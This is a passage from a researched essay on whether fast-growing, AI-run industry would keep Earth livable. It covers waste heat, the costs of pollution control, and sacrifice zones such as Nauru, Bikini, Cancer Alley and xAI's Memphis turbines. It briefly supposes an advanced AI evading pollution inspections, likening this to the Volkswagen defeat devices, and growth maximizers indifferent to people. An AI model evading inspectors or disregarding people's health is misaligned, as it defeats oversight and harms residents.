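One commenter on the essay suggested freeing land by growing food indoors. This works only if the electricity comes from somewhere else. Solar panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity, and lamps turn roughly two thirds of that into light plants can use, so the crops get about 13% of the sunlight. Plants in an open field can use about 45% of it. Indoor crops waste less light and grow all year, but the panels could still take more land than the field did.

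Launching things into space also produces heat. Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbiting data centre must run for long enough to spare the Earth more heat than its launch produced. This should be easy to achieve. A rocket like SpaceX's Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift perhaps 100 tonnes. If a data centre used 50 watts of solar power for each kilogram in orbit, it would offset its launch heat in about four months. Cooling is harder than on the ground because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of radiators.

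Weight is the greater obstacle to moving industry into orbit. At 50 watts per kilogram, moving 1,200 terawatts of industry would take about 240 million launches, which would burn as much natural gas as the world now produces in 80 years. An economy of that size would have to build most of its equipment from material mined on the Moon or asteroids, and the industry to do so would first have to grow on Earth or be launched from it.

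### Using the Earth first

A growth maximizer might therefore stay on Earth past the point where people could live there. Machines tolerate more heat than people do, but they also have limits. Climate simulations suggest that the oceans would start to evaporate irreversibly if the Earth absorbed about 10 to 20% more heat than it does now. Reaching that level would take roughly a thousand times today's energy use. An owner who didn't keep Earth livable for people might gain about four more doublings of energy use there.

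Human-centered owners could not stop this by limiting only their own growth, because everyone's waste heat warms the same planet. They would need an agreement that also bound growth maximizers, or a way to offset the heat, such as reflecting sunlight. Shulman expects such agreements to be difficult, because any country that slowed down would fear that a rival was gaining a military lead.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It, is about AI that doesn't care about people, but its reasoning applies equally to an owner who doesn't. It argues that industry starts on Earth, which has plenty of building material and an ocean for cooling, and that sparing these would take time while distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. The loss of galaxies is a weak reason to hurry, because the reachable universe shrinks by only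 about one part in five billion a year, so a ten-year delay would lose almost none of it. Delay matters much more if the owner has a rival. If both double in size every year, an owner who waits a year ends up half the rival's size.

Leaving the Earth alone at first would not make people safe either. An economy that kept growing in space might surround the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but according to the essay, someone would still have to decide to let that light through. A permanent gap would be hard to arrange, because collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than the Earth and would keep passing between the two.

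A rough calculation suggests that a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could let the Earth's sunlight through with almost no loss of power. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, about one in 70,000 would be between the Earth and some part of the Sun at any moment, and those could turn edge-on as they passed. The swarm's heat would be a bigger problem. If the swarm caught nearly all the sunlight, it would eventually have to release the same amount of energy as infrared radiation. If it did so evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight, in addition to the sunlight itself. That would be far more than enough to boil the oceans. The swarm would therefore have to point its radiators away from the Earth for as long as anyone lived there.

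## What has it cost to keep air and water clean?

No filter can catch waste heat, but factories can catch most of their smoke, acid gas and dirty water, or change their methods to make less. Rich countries have required them to do so for more than fifty years, mostly at a cost of between 1 and 3% of national output. None of those countries was doubling its output every year, so an owner of advanced AI would also need to know how the cost changes as industry grows.

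### What polluters pay

The most direct way to measure the cost of preventing or removing pollution is to ask polluters what they spend on it. US government statisticians did this for 1972 to 1994 and found that they spent roughly 1.5 to 2% of national output. In the European Union, governments, companies and households have recently spent about 2% of output on environmental protection. Most of that goes on rubbish and sewage, which towns would have to deal with even if they had no factories.

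China's headline figure for spending on pollution control covers only investment, so it leaves out most of the cost of running the equipment. This investment fell from more than 1.5% of output around 2010 to 0.7% in 2022. The concentration of fine particles in Chinese air still fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2022, while the economy grew by about 70%.

Surveys of pollution-control spending work best for equipment that has no other purpose, such as a filter on a chimney. Jorgenson and Wilcoxen (1990), in *Environmental Regulation and U.S. Economic Growth*, pointed out that companies also respond to rules by buying cleaner fuel or redesigning their production. A company that rebuilds a furnace to save fuel and cut smoke can only guess how much of the cost to report as pollution control. Surveys also miss what the company would have produced if it had spent the money on something else.

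### What factories and workers lose

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, tried to measure the production lost to air pollution rules. Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, the federal government judges every county each year against standards for several pollutants. When a county fails the standard for one pollutant, the factories there that emit that pollutant face much stricter rules. The researchers used nearly 1.2 million yearly factory records from 1972 to 1993 to study what happened when a county's status changed. They compared the polluting factories with cleaner ones in the same county and with factories in the same industry elsewhere.

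Stricter rules were associated with a 2.6% fall in productivity, which is the output a factory gets from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. This estimate left out factories that had closed and was based on revenue, so a factory that made fewer goods but charged more for them could appear unharmed. Correcting for both problems raised the estimated loss to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, which was 8.8% of manufacturing profits. Oddly, rules on carbon monoxide seemed to raise productivity, especially at refineries.

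The rules of that period generally required factories to install specific equipment, instead of setting a limit and letting them find the cheapest way to meet it. A human-centered owner with a capable AI could probably control pollution for less. On the other hand, some factories in the comparison group also had to obey pollution rules, so the true loss may have been larger.

Workers lost money too. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, used US census records to follow people whose factories came under new rules after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Together they lost more than $5.4 billion in earnings. IZA's *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016), a summary by a labour research institute, puts the average loss per worker at 20% of earlier earnings. In a 2012 draft, Walker reported that people who kept their jobs lost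 almost nothing, while those who left suffered large and lasting losses. A machine economy would avoid most of this cost, since a robot moved from a steel mill to a solar factory might need refitting but would not spend months out of work.

The same draft cites an estimate that polluting factories in the strict counties had 17% higher operating costs than similar factories elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with a productivity loss of 4.8%, and it shows how much estimates can vary with the method, even for one law in one country.

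### The cost to a whole economy

Money spent on filters can't be spent on machine tools, so an economy that controls pollution builds up less production equipment. To measure this effect, Jorgenson and Wilcoxen built a 35-industry model of the US economy. They used data from 1947 to 1985 to estimate how each industry changed its purchases when prices changed, then ran the model with and without pollution rules.

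Without the rules, long-run output was 2.59% higher. Equipment for cleaning up industry accounted for more of the difference than either the running costs of industrial controls or the controls on cars. The rules made new capital goods more expensive, so companies bought fewer of them. Removing all the rules lowered the price of investment goods by 4.5% and eventually increased the economy's capital by 3.8%.

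Pollution rules slowed economic growth by about 0.19 percentage points a year as they came in between 1973 and 1985. Growth had dropped from 3.7% to 2.5%, so pollution control explained about a sixth of the slowdown. This estimate is high, several times what previous studies had found. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on the U.S. Economy* (Ferris, Garbaccio and colleagues, 2017) describes the effects in the early studies as measurable but not severe. Jorgenson and Wilcoxen expected the 1990 amendments to cost a further 0.6% of output (*The Economic Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, 1993).

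In the model, the slowdown in growth was temporary. Output ultimately depended on how many hours people could work, which pollution rules didn't change, so it settled about 2.6% lower and then grew at its old pace. A machine economy can build its own workers, so its growth would not return to the old rate. If it reinvested everything and its investment goods cost as much extra as in the model, its growth rate would stay about 4.5% lower. An economy that would have doubled every 12 months would instead take about 12.6 months, and after ten years a rival without the rules would be 37% larger. That is a modest handicap, but the usual economic estimates don't show it. These figures assume that robot factories would need about the same pollution equipment as American industry did in 1983.

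The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared a future with the 1990 changes to one in which controls stayed as they were in 1990. *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011) put the direct cost at about $65 billion in 2020 and the benefits at more than 30 times that. It estimated that the changes would prevent over 230,000 early deaths in 2020 alone, at a cost of less than $300,000 per death prevented. EPA was assessing its own programme, which is a reason for some suspicion, and the total benefit depends heavily on the money value it puts on a life. But even if the benefits were a tenth as large, they would still exceed the costs.

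About 85% of those benefits came from people living longer because they breathed fewer fine particles. A growth maximizer would get none of that benefit, so the $65 billion cost matters more to the competition between owners than the 30-to-1 ratio of benefits to costs.

Air pollution from US factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, although output grew. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, attribute most of the fall to regulation and little to better productivity. They sorted production into 1,440 products and found that factories were mostly making the same things with less pollution, so the fall did not come from a shift to cleaner goods. They then used a model to express all the overlapping rules as a single tax on pollution, and this implied tax more than doubled. They found no such rise for carbon dioxide, which the rules did not cover.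 Greater efficiency alone would therefore probably not make growth maximizers much cleaner, and they would presumably clean up only where the pollution hurt their own machines.

### Why clean rivers look like a worse bargain

The record for water is less encouraging. *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019) reports that US government and industry have spent over $1 trillion on water pollution since 1972, or about $100 per person per year. More than half the length of US rivers and streams still violates water quality standards.

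Keiser and Shapiro collected 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 places. The share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001, and federal grants for sewage plants caused part of the improvement. Making one mile of river fishable for a year through these grants cost about $1.5 million. Keiser and Shapiro also checked house prices, since people should pay more to live near a cleaner river. Home values rose, but the total increase was less than the grants had cost.

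Keiser, Kling and Shapiro (2018), in *The low but uncertain measured benefits of US water quality policy*, reviewed about 20 evaluations and also found that most put the benefits well below the costs. In the median study, a dollar of spending bought 37 cents of benefit. The true figure may be higher because, as Keiser told Iowa State University, most analyses count little or no effect on health, though that could be right because towns filter and treat water before anyone drinks it.

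With filtering, keeping people alive costs much less than keeping rivers clean. Desalinating seawater costs at most about a dollar per cubic metre at a large plant. Even if every river were poisonous, producing the 9 cubic kilometres that people drink each year would cost around $9 billion, less than 0.01% of world output, plus the cost of pipes and tankers. Replacing all the water that farms withdraw would cost far more, about $2.8 trillion a year, or roughly 2.5% of world output.

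The table converts the main estimates into shares of output. They overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Estimate | What it counts | Rough share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Jorgenson and Wilcoxen | Long-run loss from US pollution rules made before 1990 | 2.6% |
| European statistics | All spending on environmental protection | 2% |
| Chinese statistics | Investment in pollution control, 2022 | 0.7% |
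| EPA | Direct cost of the 1990 air rules in 2020 | 0.4% |
| Keiser and colleagues | US spending on cleaner rivers and lakes since 1960 | 0.4% |
| Greenstone and colleagues | Factory production lost to US air rules, 1972–1993 | 0.3% |
| Walker | Earnings lost after the 1990 air rules | Under 0.1% of one year's output, once |

### If output grew a hundredfold

If industrial output grows a hundredfold and the law holds total pollution at today's level, each unit of output can cause only a hundredth as much pollution as it does now. The cost of meeting that limit depends on how quickly pollution gets harder to remove as less of it remains. Two simple curves, meant as illustrations rather than forecasts, give very different costs.

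On the gentle curve, each halving of pollution per unit of output costs another 0.5% of output. Getting down to a hundredth takes about 6.6 halvings:

6.6 × 0.5% ≈ 3.3% of output.

On the steep curve, the first halving also costs 0.5%, but after that the cost rises in inverse proportion to the pollution that remains. If *r* is the remaining fraction, the cost is 0.5% × (1/*r* − 1). With *r* at one hundredth, this gives:

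0.5% × 99 ≈ 50% of output.

| Growth in output | Cost on the gentle curve | Cost on the steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 100 times | 3.3% | 50% |
| 200 times | 3.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 times | 5% | Impossible |

If an economy would double every year by reinvesting everything, paying for abatement on the gentle curve would delay its hundredfold growth by about six weeks. On the steep curve, the delay would be about a year. The economy also could never grow much beyond 200 times its starting size, because cleaning up would then use everything it made, whereas a growth maximizer would keep growing past that point.

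Holding pollution at today's level would also leave people breathing bad air. The average person now breathes about 30 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, six times the World Health Organization's guideline. Some of that is natural dust, but if industry had to remove the whole excess as well, pollution per unit of output would have to fall 600-fold. This would cost 4.6% of output on the gentle curve and three times total output on the steep one.

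### Which curve has real technology followed?

There are physical reasons to expect both curves. Suppose a filter stops half of the dust in a stream of air. A second filter behind it can stop half of what is left, and it costs about as much as the first because it handles the same amount of air, so each halving costs about the same. A factory that instead dilutes its fumes with fresh air has to double the airflow each time it halves the concentration, so the cost rises in inverse proportion to the concentration that remains.

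Sulfur scrubbers have done better than the gentle curve predicts. A scrubber sprays water and limestone through a power station's exhaust, and the limestone absorbs the sulfur dioxide. Early models in the 1970s removed perhaps three quarters of the gas and broke down often. By the mid-1990s, new ones removed 95% or more and cost about half as much to build. Good ones now remove about 98%. On the steep curve, going from 75% to 98% removal would have raised the cost roughly sixteenfold.

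Cars match the hundredfold case even more closely, because the EPA describes new ones as about 99% cleaner than 1970 models. Most of the reduction comes from the catalytic converter, a metal-coated honeycomb in the exhaust pipe that turns harmful gases into mostly harmless ones. Jorgenson and Wilcoxen's work implies that emission controls added about 7% to the price of a car in the 1980s, when they removed roughly 90% of the pollution. Going from 90% to 99% should have added another 7% to the price on the gentle curve and 70% on the steep one. The EPA expected its last two big rounds of standards to add no more than a few hundred dollars, or about 1%, to the price of a vehicle.

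A whole country is a fairer test than individual success stories, which may be a biased sample because people mostly remember the technologies that worked. Since 1970, US emissions of the most common air pollutants have fallen by almost 80% while output has more than quadrupled, so pollution per unit of output has fallen about twentyfold. The gentle curve implies that this cost 2.2% of output, and the steep curve implies 9.5%. None of the national estimates in the table is close to 9.5%. But some of the improvement came from importing steel and other dirty goods and from growth in services such as health care, so the real curve is probably steeper than this comparison suggests.

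Shapiro and Walker's model gives another estimate. It treats the implied tax on pollution as a fixed share of factories' costs, which they put at just over 1%. If the same relationship held at much lower pollution levels, each halving would cost about 0.8% of factory output, and a hundredfold reduction would cost about 5%. The model assumes something close to the gentle curve, so this estimate is not independent evidence for it. The hundredfold figure also extrapolates well beyond their data, in which factories had cut pollution per unit of output by only about two thirds.

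Sometimes a replacement removes the pollutant completely, and then growth hardly matters. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out refrigerants and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the phase-out would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060, or about $3 billion a year, which was 0.01% of world output at the time. Refrigerators with coolants that don't harm the ozone layer won't damage it, however many people build. Replacing coal power with solar panels has much the same effect on sulfur pollution.

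The steep curve is most plausible for pollution that comes from many small, scattered sources, such as tyre dust, leaking pipes or fertilizer that washes off fields. These sources have no chimney to put a filter on, and the ones that are cheapest to fix usually get fixed first. Scattered pollution is one reason so many American rivers are still dirty. US law controls sewage plants and factory pipes fairly strictly but leaves most farm runoff to voluntary efforts.

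Filters also don't destroy what they catch. Scrubbers turn sulfur into gypsum, which builders can use for plasterboard. But a hundred times as much industry could produce far more gypsum, ash and sludge than anyone wanted, and someone would have to bury the excess where it could not reach the groundwater.

The evidence suggests that costs rise gently as large factories and vehicles cut their pollution further. A reasonable guess is that a hundredfold reduction would cost perhaps 3 to 5% of output, but nobody has tested a reduction that large across a whole economy.

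### Why the past may be a poor guide

Past regulators had decades to respond to harmful chemicals. Chemists introduced the worst ozone-destroying chemicals around 1930, scientists recognised the danger only in 1974, and the treaty to limit them took another thirteen years. If an industry doubled every year, production of a new chemical could grow from a pilot plant to a thousand times that scale in a decade, long before anyone noticed a slow effect on people or the atmosphere. AI might speed up the chemistry, but it can't make a cancer that takes twenty years to develop appear sooner in people who inhaled the chemical that caused it.

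One benefit of fast growth would be less need to fit pollution controls to old equipment. Much of the early spending in the United States went on fitting controls to old factories, and Jorgenson and Wilcoxen found that the share of investment going to pollution control fell after a peak in the early 1970s. In an economy that doubles every year, at least half of the equipment is less than a year old, so a standard applied only to new equipment could cover most of industry within two or three years.

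Standards can also disappear quickly. In 2025, President Trump exempted dozens of coal power stations for two years from stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals, and in early 2026 the EPA repealed those limits, leaving weaker ones from 2012 in force. In February 2026 the agency also withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and ended the federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks that depended on it. It had already stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone when assessing new rules, although reducing fine particles had accounted for most of the benefits in its earlier study.

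The Clean Air Act is still law, and opponents sued over the repeals. The older limits on soot and sulfur have lasted for decades under both parties. The recent changes show that an administration can withdraw newer protections within about a year, even in a rich country whose people live with the results.

Pollution-control equipment can outlast the rules that required it, but it only works if someone keeps paying to run it. In the 2010s, some US power stations turned down the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides because pollution permits had become cheaper than running it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions properly only during official tests. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. If a filter uses fuel or wears out parts, a polluter has a reason to disable it, even though the polluter may gain nothing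 from the pollution itself. A growth maximizer would always have this reason, so pollution control would also need inspectors. Historical cost estimates include some spending on inspections, but nobody designed those inspections to catch an advanced AI trying to evade them.

The people who made the rules also had to breathe the air. In the summer of 1858, the sewage in the Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly use the rooms overlooking the river. After years of argument, they passed a law within weeks to pay for new sewers. In 1952, smog filled the streets around the same building, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later. An AI system has no lungs, and a rich owner can live behind good filters, so neither would feel the same pressure to act. Even lawmakers whose air was as polluted as the national average seldom lived next to smelters.

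## Why have some inhabited places been ruined anyway?

Rich countries have been able to afford clean air and water, at a cost of a few percent of output. Yet some of them have poisoned particular places, or stripped them bare, while people lived there. Such a place is a *sacrifice zone* if the damage continues because the residents lack the power to stop it. If people without power often go unprotected even when protection is cheap, a low cost of reducing pollution would not be enough to keep people safe from a growth maximizer.

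### How the term spread

The phrase was first used during the Cold War for land that nuclear tests had made uninhabitable, according to *The right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* (Boyd, 2022), a report by the United Nations' special rapporteur on human rights and the environment. An American report of the 1970s used a similar phrase, "national sacrifice area", for dry Western land that coal mining might ruin for good.

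The journalist Steve Lerner applied the idea to neighbourhoods in his book *Sacrifice Zones* (2010), adapting a government term, as Little notes in a review also titled *Sacrifice Zones*. Lerner spent two years visiting 12 polluted American communities. Bullard (2011), in another review titled *Sacrifice Zones*, considered the result irrefutable proof that Americans do not get equal protection. Because Lerner looked for badly polluted places, the 12 communities show that protection can fail but not how often it does.

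Boyd uses the term "sacrifice zone" for places where living amid heavy contamination devastates people's health and violates their rights. One of his examples is Kabwe in Zambia, where lead mining and smelting have left 95% of children with raised levels of lead in their blood. His definition is based on how bad the harm is and doesn't include why nobody stopped it. If it included a lack of power, these places couldn't be used as evidence that a lack of power caused the damage.

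### Phosphate mining on Nauru and Banaba

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, and Banaba, about 300 kilometres to the east, covers 6. Phosphate rock, the raw material for much of the world's fertilizer, once covered most of both islands. A British company started mining Banaba in 1900, after promising the islanders £50 a year for the rights, and started mining Nauru a few years later. From 1920, a commission owned by Britain, Australia and New Zealand ran the mines. It sold phosphate to Australian and New Zealand farmers at roughly the cost of production, usually well below the world price.

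Mining removed the soil and left jagged pillars of coral rock across about 80% of Nauru and 90% of Banaba. In the 1980s, a commission of inquiry set up by Nauru estimated that restoring the island would cost a little over A$200 million. Nauru had exported about 70 million tonnes of phosphate by then, so restoration would have cost about A$3 per tonne, less than a tenth of the phosphate's price. The real cost may be higher, since Nauru has restored very little land.

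When the Banabans refused to give up more land in the late 1920s, the colonial government took it. In 1945, British officials moved most of the surviving islanders to Rabi, in Fiji, about 2,000 kilometres away. The Banabans sued in London, and in 1976 a judge ruled that courts could not enforce any duty the Crown owed them. The British, Australian and New Zealand governments later paid them A$10 million.

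The Nauruans did better. They won independence in 1968, took over the mine, and for a time had one of the highest average incomes in the world. They sued Australia at the International Court of Justice, and Australia settled for A$107 million in 1993. But after independence, Nauru itself mined about two thirds of the ruined land. Political power got the Nauruans a much better price for their island but did not keep it from being ruined.

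### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

Boyd counts more than 60 American nuclear tests at or near Bikini and Enewetak atolls between 1946 and 1958. Together, the tests had about a hundred times the force of all the above-ground tests in Nevada. The United States gained a tested hydrogen bomb, which it believed it needed against the Soviet Union.

The worst exposure came from a test at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and radioactive coral dust fell on Rongelap, an atoll more than 150 kilometres away, where children played in it. The US Navy removed the residents two days later, when many were already ill.

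A ship could have collected the 64 people on Rongelap before the test, as the navy had done in 1946 before two much smaller explosions. Whatever the case for testing the bomb, keeping these people out of the dust would have cost almost nothing.

The islands were then a United Nations trust territory under American administration, so the islanders had no vote in the country testing bombs there. In 1954 they petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the tests continued for four more years. A 1986 agreement between the two governments set up a $150 million fund and closed American courts to the islanders' claims. A tribunal later awarded them more than $2 billion, but the fund could pay only a small part. Boyd reports that cancer, birth defects and psychological trauma are still more common there.

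Nuclear tests also endangered American voters. Fallout from the smaller bombs tested in Nevada drifted over towns in Utah, and Congress didn't agree to compensate people there until 1990.

### The petrochemical corridor in Louisiana

More than 150 refineries and chemical plants stand along the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, in a district that critics call Cancer Alley. Boyd reports that it contains seven of the ten US census tracts with the highest estimated cancer risk from air pollution, and that cancer rates in several of its mainly Black communities are far above the national average. Louisiana's cancer registry has generally found that rates for the district as a whole are close to those in the rest of the state. Both could be true, because a few badly affected neighbourhoods may barely change the average for a large district, and small communities have too few cases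 for their rates to be measured precisely.

The clearest measurements come from around a plant in St. John the Baptist Parish that made neoprene, a synthetic rubber, and released chloroprene, which the EPA considers a likely cause of cancer. Boyd reports a 2020 concentration 8,000 times the agency's acceptable level. That was probably a brief peak, because the agency later said in a lawsuit that long-term averages near the plant were up to 14 times the acceptable level, which is still high for people who live there all their lives.

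Denka, the plant's owner, said it had spent about $35 million to cut emissions by about 85%. The agency sued in 2023 to force further cuts. The Trump administration dropped the case in March 2025, but Denka stopped production two months later anyway, giving the cost of pollution controls as one reason. So the first large reduction was affordable, but the rest may have cost more than this plant could earn. Elsewhere in the corridor, companies and their customers get cheap chemicals, and the state gets jobs.

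Residents have had more success against proposed plants than existing ones. In 1998 their opposition led Shintech, a plastics maker, to abandon plans for a large plant in St. James Parish and build a smaller one upriver. People who live beside an operating plant can sue or move away, but moving is hard for the many who own houses that few others would buy.

### Gas turbines around Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. It wanted electricity sooner than the local grid could provide, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. At the first site, Colossus 1, it ran as many as 35 before the county granted a permit for 15 in July 2025. The permit requires *selective catalytic reduction*, which uses ammonia to turn most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form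 fine particles.

The turbines for Colossus 2 stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there told xAI that it needed no permit if the turbines were mobile and stayed for less than 12 months, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. By August 2026 the company had installed 69 turbines, only 14 of which had catalytic equipment.

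Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure the resulting pollution. They compared nitrogen dioxide near the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometres away, and compared 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half, the most unusual increase at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and readings sorted by wind direction showed the extra pollution downwind of the site.

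About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two thirds of them are in Tennessee, whose government had no say over the turbines, and 76% are Black. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor, and the nearest recently active one is 25 kilometres away.

The turbines' emissions are disputed. Qiang and colleagues used the turbine models and their running time to estimate 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gas deliveries to the site later in the summer implied a similar figure. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used satellite images to estimate 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times what the permit for the planned permanent plant implies. Their method had underestimated emissions at seven power stations with chimney monitors, so they multiplied their result by 1.78. Without that correction,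 their estimate would still be more than twice that of Qiang and colleagues.

Using the lower figure, Qiang and colleagues calculated that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year through fine particles. If the higher figure is right and deaths rise in proportion, there would be about 18 a year. Neither estimate includes asthma or deaths from other pollutants. Most of those who die would not live near the turbines, because the particles form slowly as the wind carries the gas away. Only half of the deaths occur within about 150 kilometres.

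Catalytic equipment on the other turbines would prevent 88% of these deaths. It costs about $13,100 to $14,300 per tonne of nitrogen oxides removed when fitted to new turbines and used for 30 years. At that price, removing nearly nine tenths of the emissions in the lower estimate would cost about $23 million a year. xAI has invested more than $20 billion in the project, according to IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'*, so the equipment would cost roughly 0.1% of the investment each year.

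Delay would probably cost xAI more than the equipment would. If $20 billion of computers earned 10% a year, leaving them idle for a month would cost about $170 million. A company in a race would therefore pay for clean turbines if they were ready but might not wait for them. The same would be true of owners whose industry doubles every year, because a month's delay would leave them with about 6% less output than a rival that didn't wait.

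### What residents and the company did

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 for running turbines without permits. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, puts the nearest homes half a mile away. The NAACP also appealed against the permit Mississippi had issued in March for 41 permanent turbines. According to the NAACP (2026), the state held the permit hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from the people who would live near the plant.

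xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, and that the NAACP had no right to sue. In June the Justice Department also tried to stop the case. It said that a shutdown would threaten the power supply for AI that supports military operations, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026). An official statement went further and said that the US military had used xAI's Grok model in recent attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

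The court rejected both attempts in October. Judge Debra Brown ruled that turbines on trailers are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided whether to order a shutdown while the case continued. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

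xAI has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a 1.2-gigawatt plant that has a permit. Environmental groups replied that the agreement allows another year of illegal pollution, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. The removal dates depend mostly on when each turbine arrived. xAI is due to remove the cleaner turbines first, so Qiang and colleagues expect the remaining ones to pollute about 16% more per unit of capacity in January 2027 than the fleet did in December.

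Southaven is a doubtful example of a sacrifice zone by Boyd's standard, because the measured harm is far smaller than in the Marshall Islands or Kabwe. Companies are developing 189 gigawatts of gas power for American data centres. If all of it ran without catalytic equipment in places like Southaven, the lower estimate would imply about 640 deaths a year. That would be a serious public health problem but would not threaten human survival. The case is more useful as a recent example of how quickly an AI company can get ahead of regulation, and of residents who can take the company to court but lack the power to stop the turbines.

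### Four explanations

The islanders' lack of political power is the simplest explanation for the Pacific cases. The people who made the decisions did not need the islanders' votes, and the islanders could not take the land back. In 1995, James Hamilton tested this idea in the United States by studying which hazardous waste companies planned to expand. Companies were more likely to plan an expansion where fewer people voted, even after he allowed for race and income. A company could reasonably take low turnout as a sign that residents would not organise, though low turnout isn't the same as low power.

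Cheap land could produce the same pattern without anyone looking for weak neighbours, because factories need a lot of space and poor people live where housing is cheap. This surely explains part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it. In *PM2.5 polluters disproportionately and systemically affect people of color*, Tessum and colleagues (2021) worked out how much each type of source adds to the fine-particle pollution that different groups breathe. Nearly every major type added to the racial gap in exposure, and the gap existed at every income level. Scientific American reported that Black Americans breathed more than the average amount from all 14 groups of sources. Land prices may also reflect past discrimination, since segregation kept many Black families out of more expensive districts.

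Another possibility is that pollution came first. A new plant lowers rents nearby, richer residents leave, and poorer people move in. Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh found signs of this in California, where places with less toxic air gained residents. But Paul Mohai and Robin Saha, who studied American hazardous waste sites opened over three decades, found that the neighbourhoods were already disproportionately poor and non-white when the sites opened. Migration can't explain Nauru, Banaba or Rongelap. Many of the Black communities in Louisiana's corridor descend from people freed from slavery on plantations that chemical companies later bought.

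The last explanation is that poor people are less willing to pay for clean air because they need the money for other things. This is true of some choices, such as when a family sensibly takes a dirtier flat near a better job. But willingness to pay depends on how much money people have, so a low figure does not show that they mind the pollution less. It also matters who has the right to the air. If residents do, the relevant figure is what they would charge for permission to pollute it, and nobody asked the people of Southaven what they would charge xAI.

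The evidence doesn't cleanly separate the four explanations. Poverty makes it harder both to move and to hire a lawyer, and a neighbourhood that loses its richer residents often loses influence too. Political power is the best-supported explanation for why the damage continued after people complained.

### How a cost-benefit rule can send pollution to the poor

In December 1991, a memo circulated at the World Bank under the name of its chief economist, Lawrence Summers. Its subject was whether the Bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. An economist on his staff later said he had drafted it, and Summers said it was meant ironically. The memo is still a clear example of an argument that people also make in earnest.

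*The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991) measured the cost of harmful pollution by the earnings people lose when they fall ill or die. By that measure, pollution costs least where wages are lowest, and the memo called the logic of dumping toxic waste there "impeccable". It also argued that the first units of pollution probably do little harm, so places with clean air can absorb some at low cost, and that people care more about rare cancers once they are rich enough to live to the age when they might get them.

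Suppose a factory's smoke kills ten people a year wherever it stands, and a filter that would prevent these deaths costs $2 million a year. In a rich country, where each of the dead would have earned another $1 million, the rule counts $10 million of damage and recommends the filter. In a poor country, where each would have earned another $20,000, the rule counts only $200,000 of damage. It therefore recommends moving the factory there and leaving the filter off, although the smoke would still kill ten people a year.

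Joan Martinez-Alier, an ecological economist, summarised this as "the poor sell cheap", a phrase that EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers’ Principle* (2013) traces to 1994. But the poor often don't sell anything. The rule adds up gains and losses as if the winners could compensate the losers, but doesn't require them to. It also treats low wages as a fact of nature, although a colonial government may have caused them. The EPA avoids part of the problem by giving every American life the same money value, whatever the person earns.

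The memo can reasonably be defended only if the people who breathe the smoke get to choose and receive the benefit. People in a poor country may prefer a dirty factory with jobs to clean air without them, and a ban would take that choice away. But a government can accept the factory and keep the money while other people get ill. Dangerous goods often move in the direction the memo described. Boyd reports that in 2018 European companies planned to export more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides banned in the European Union.

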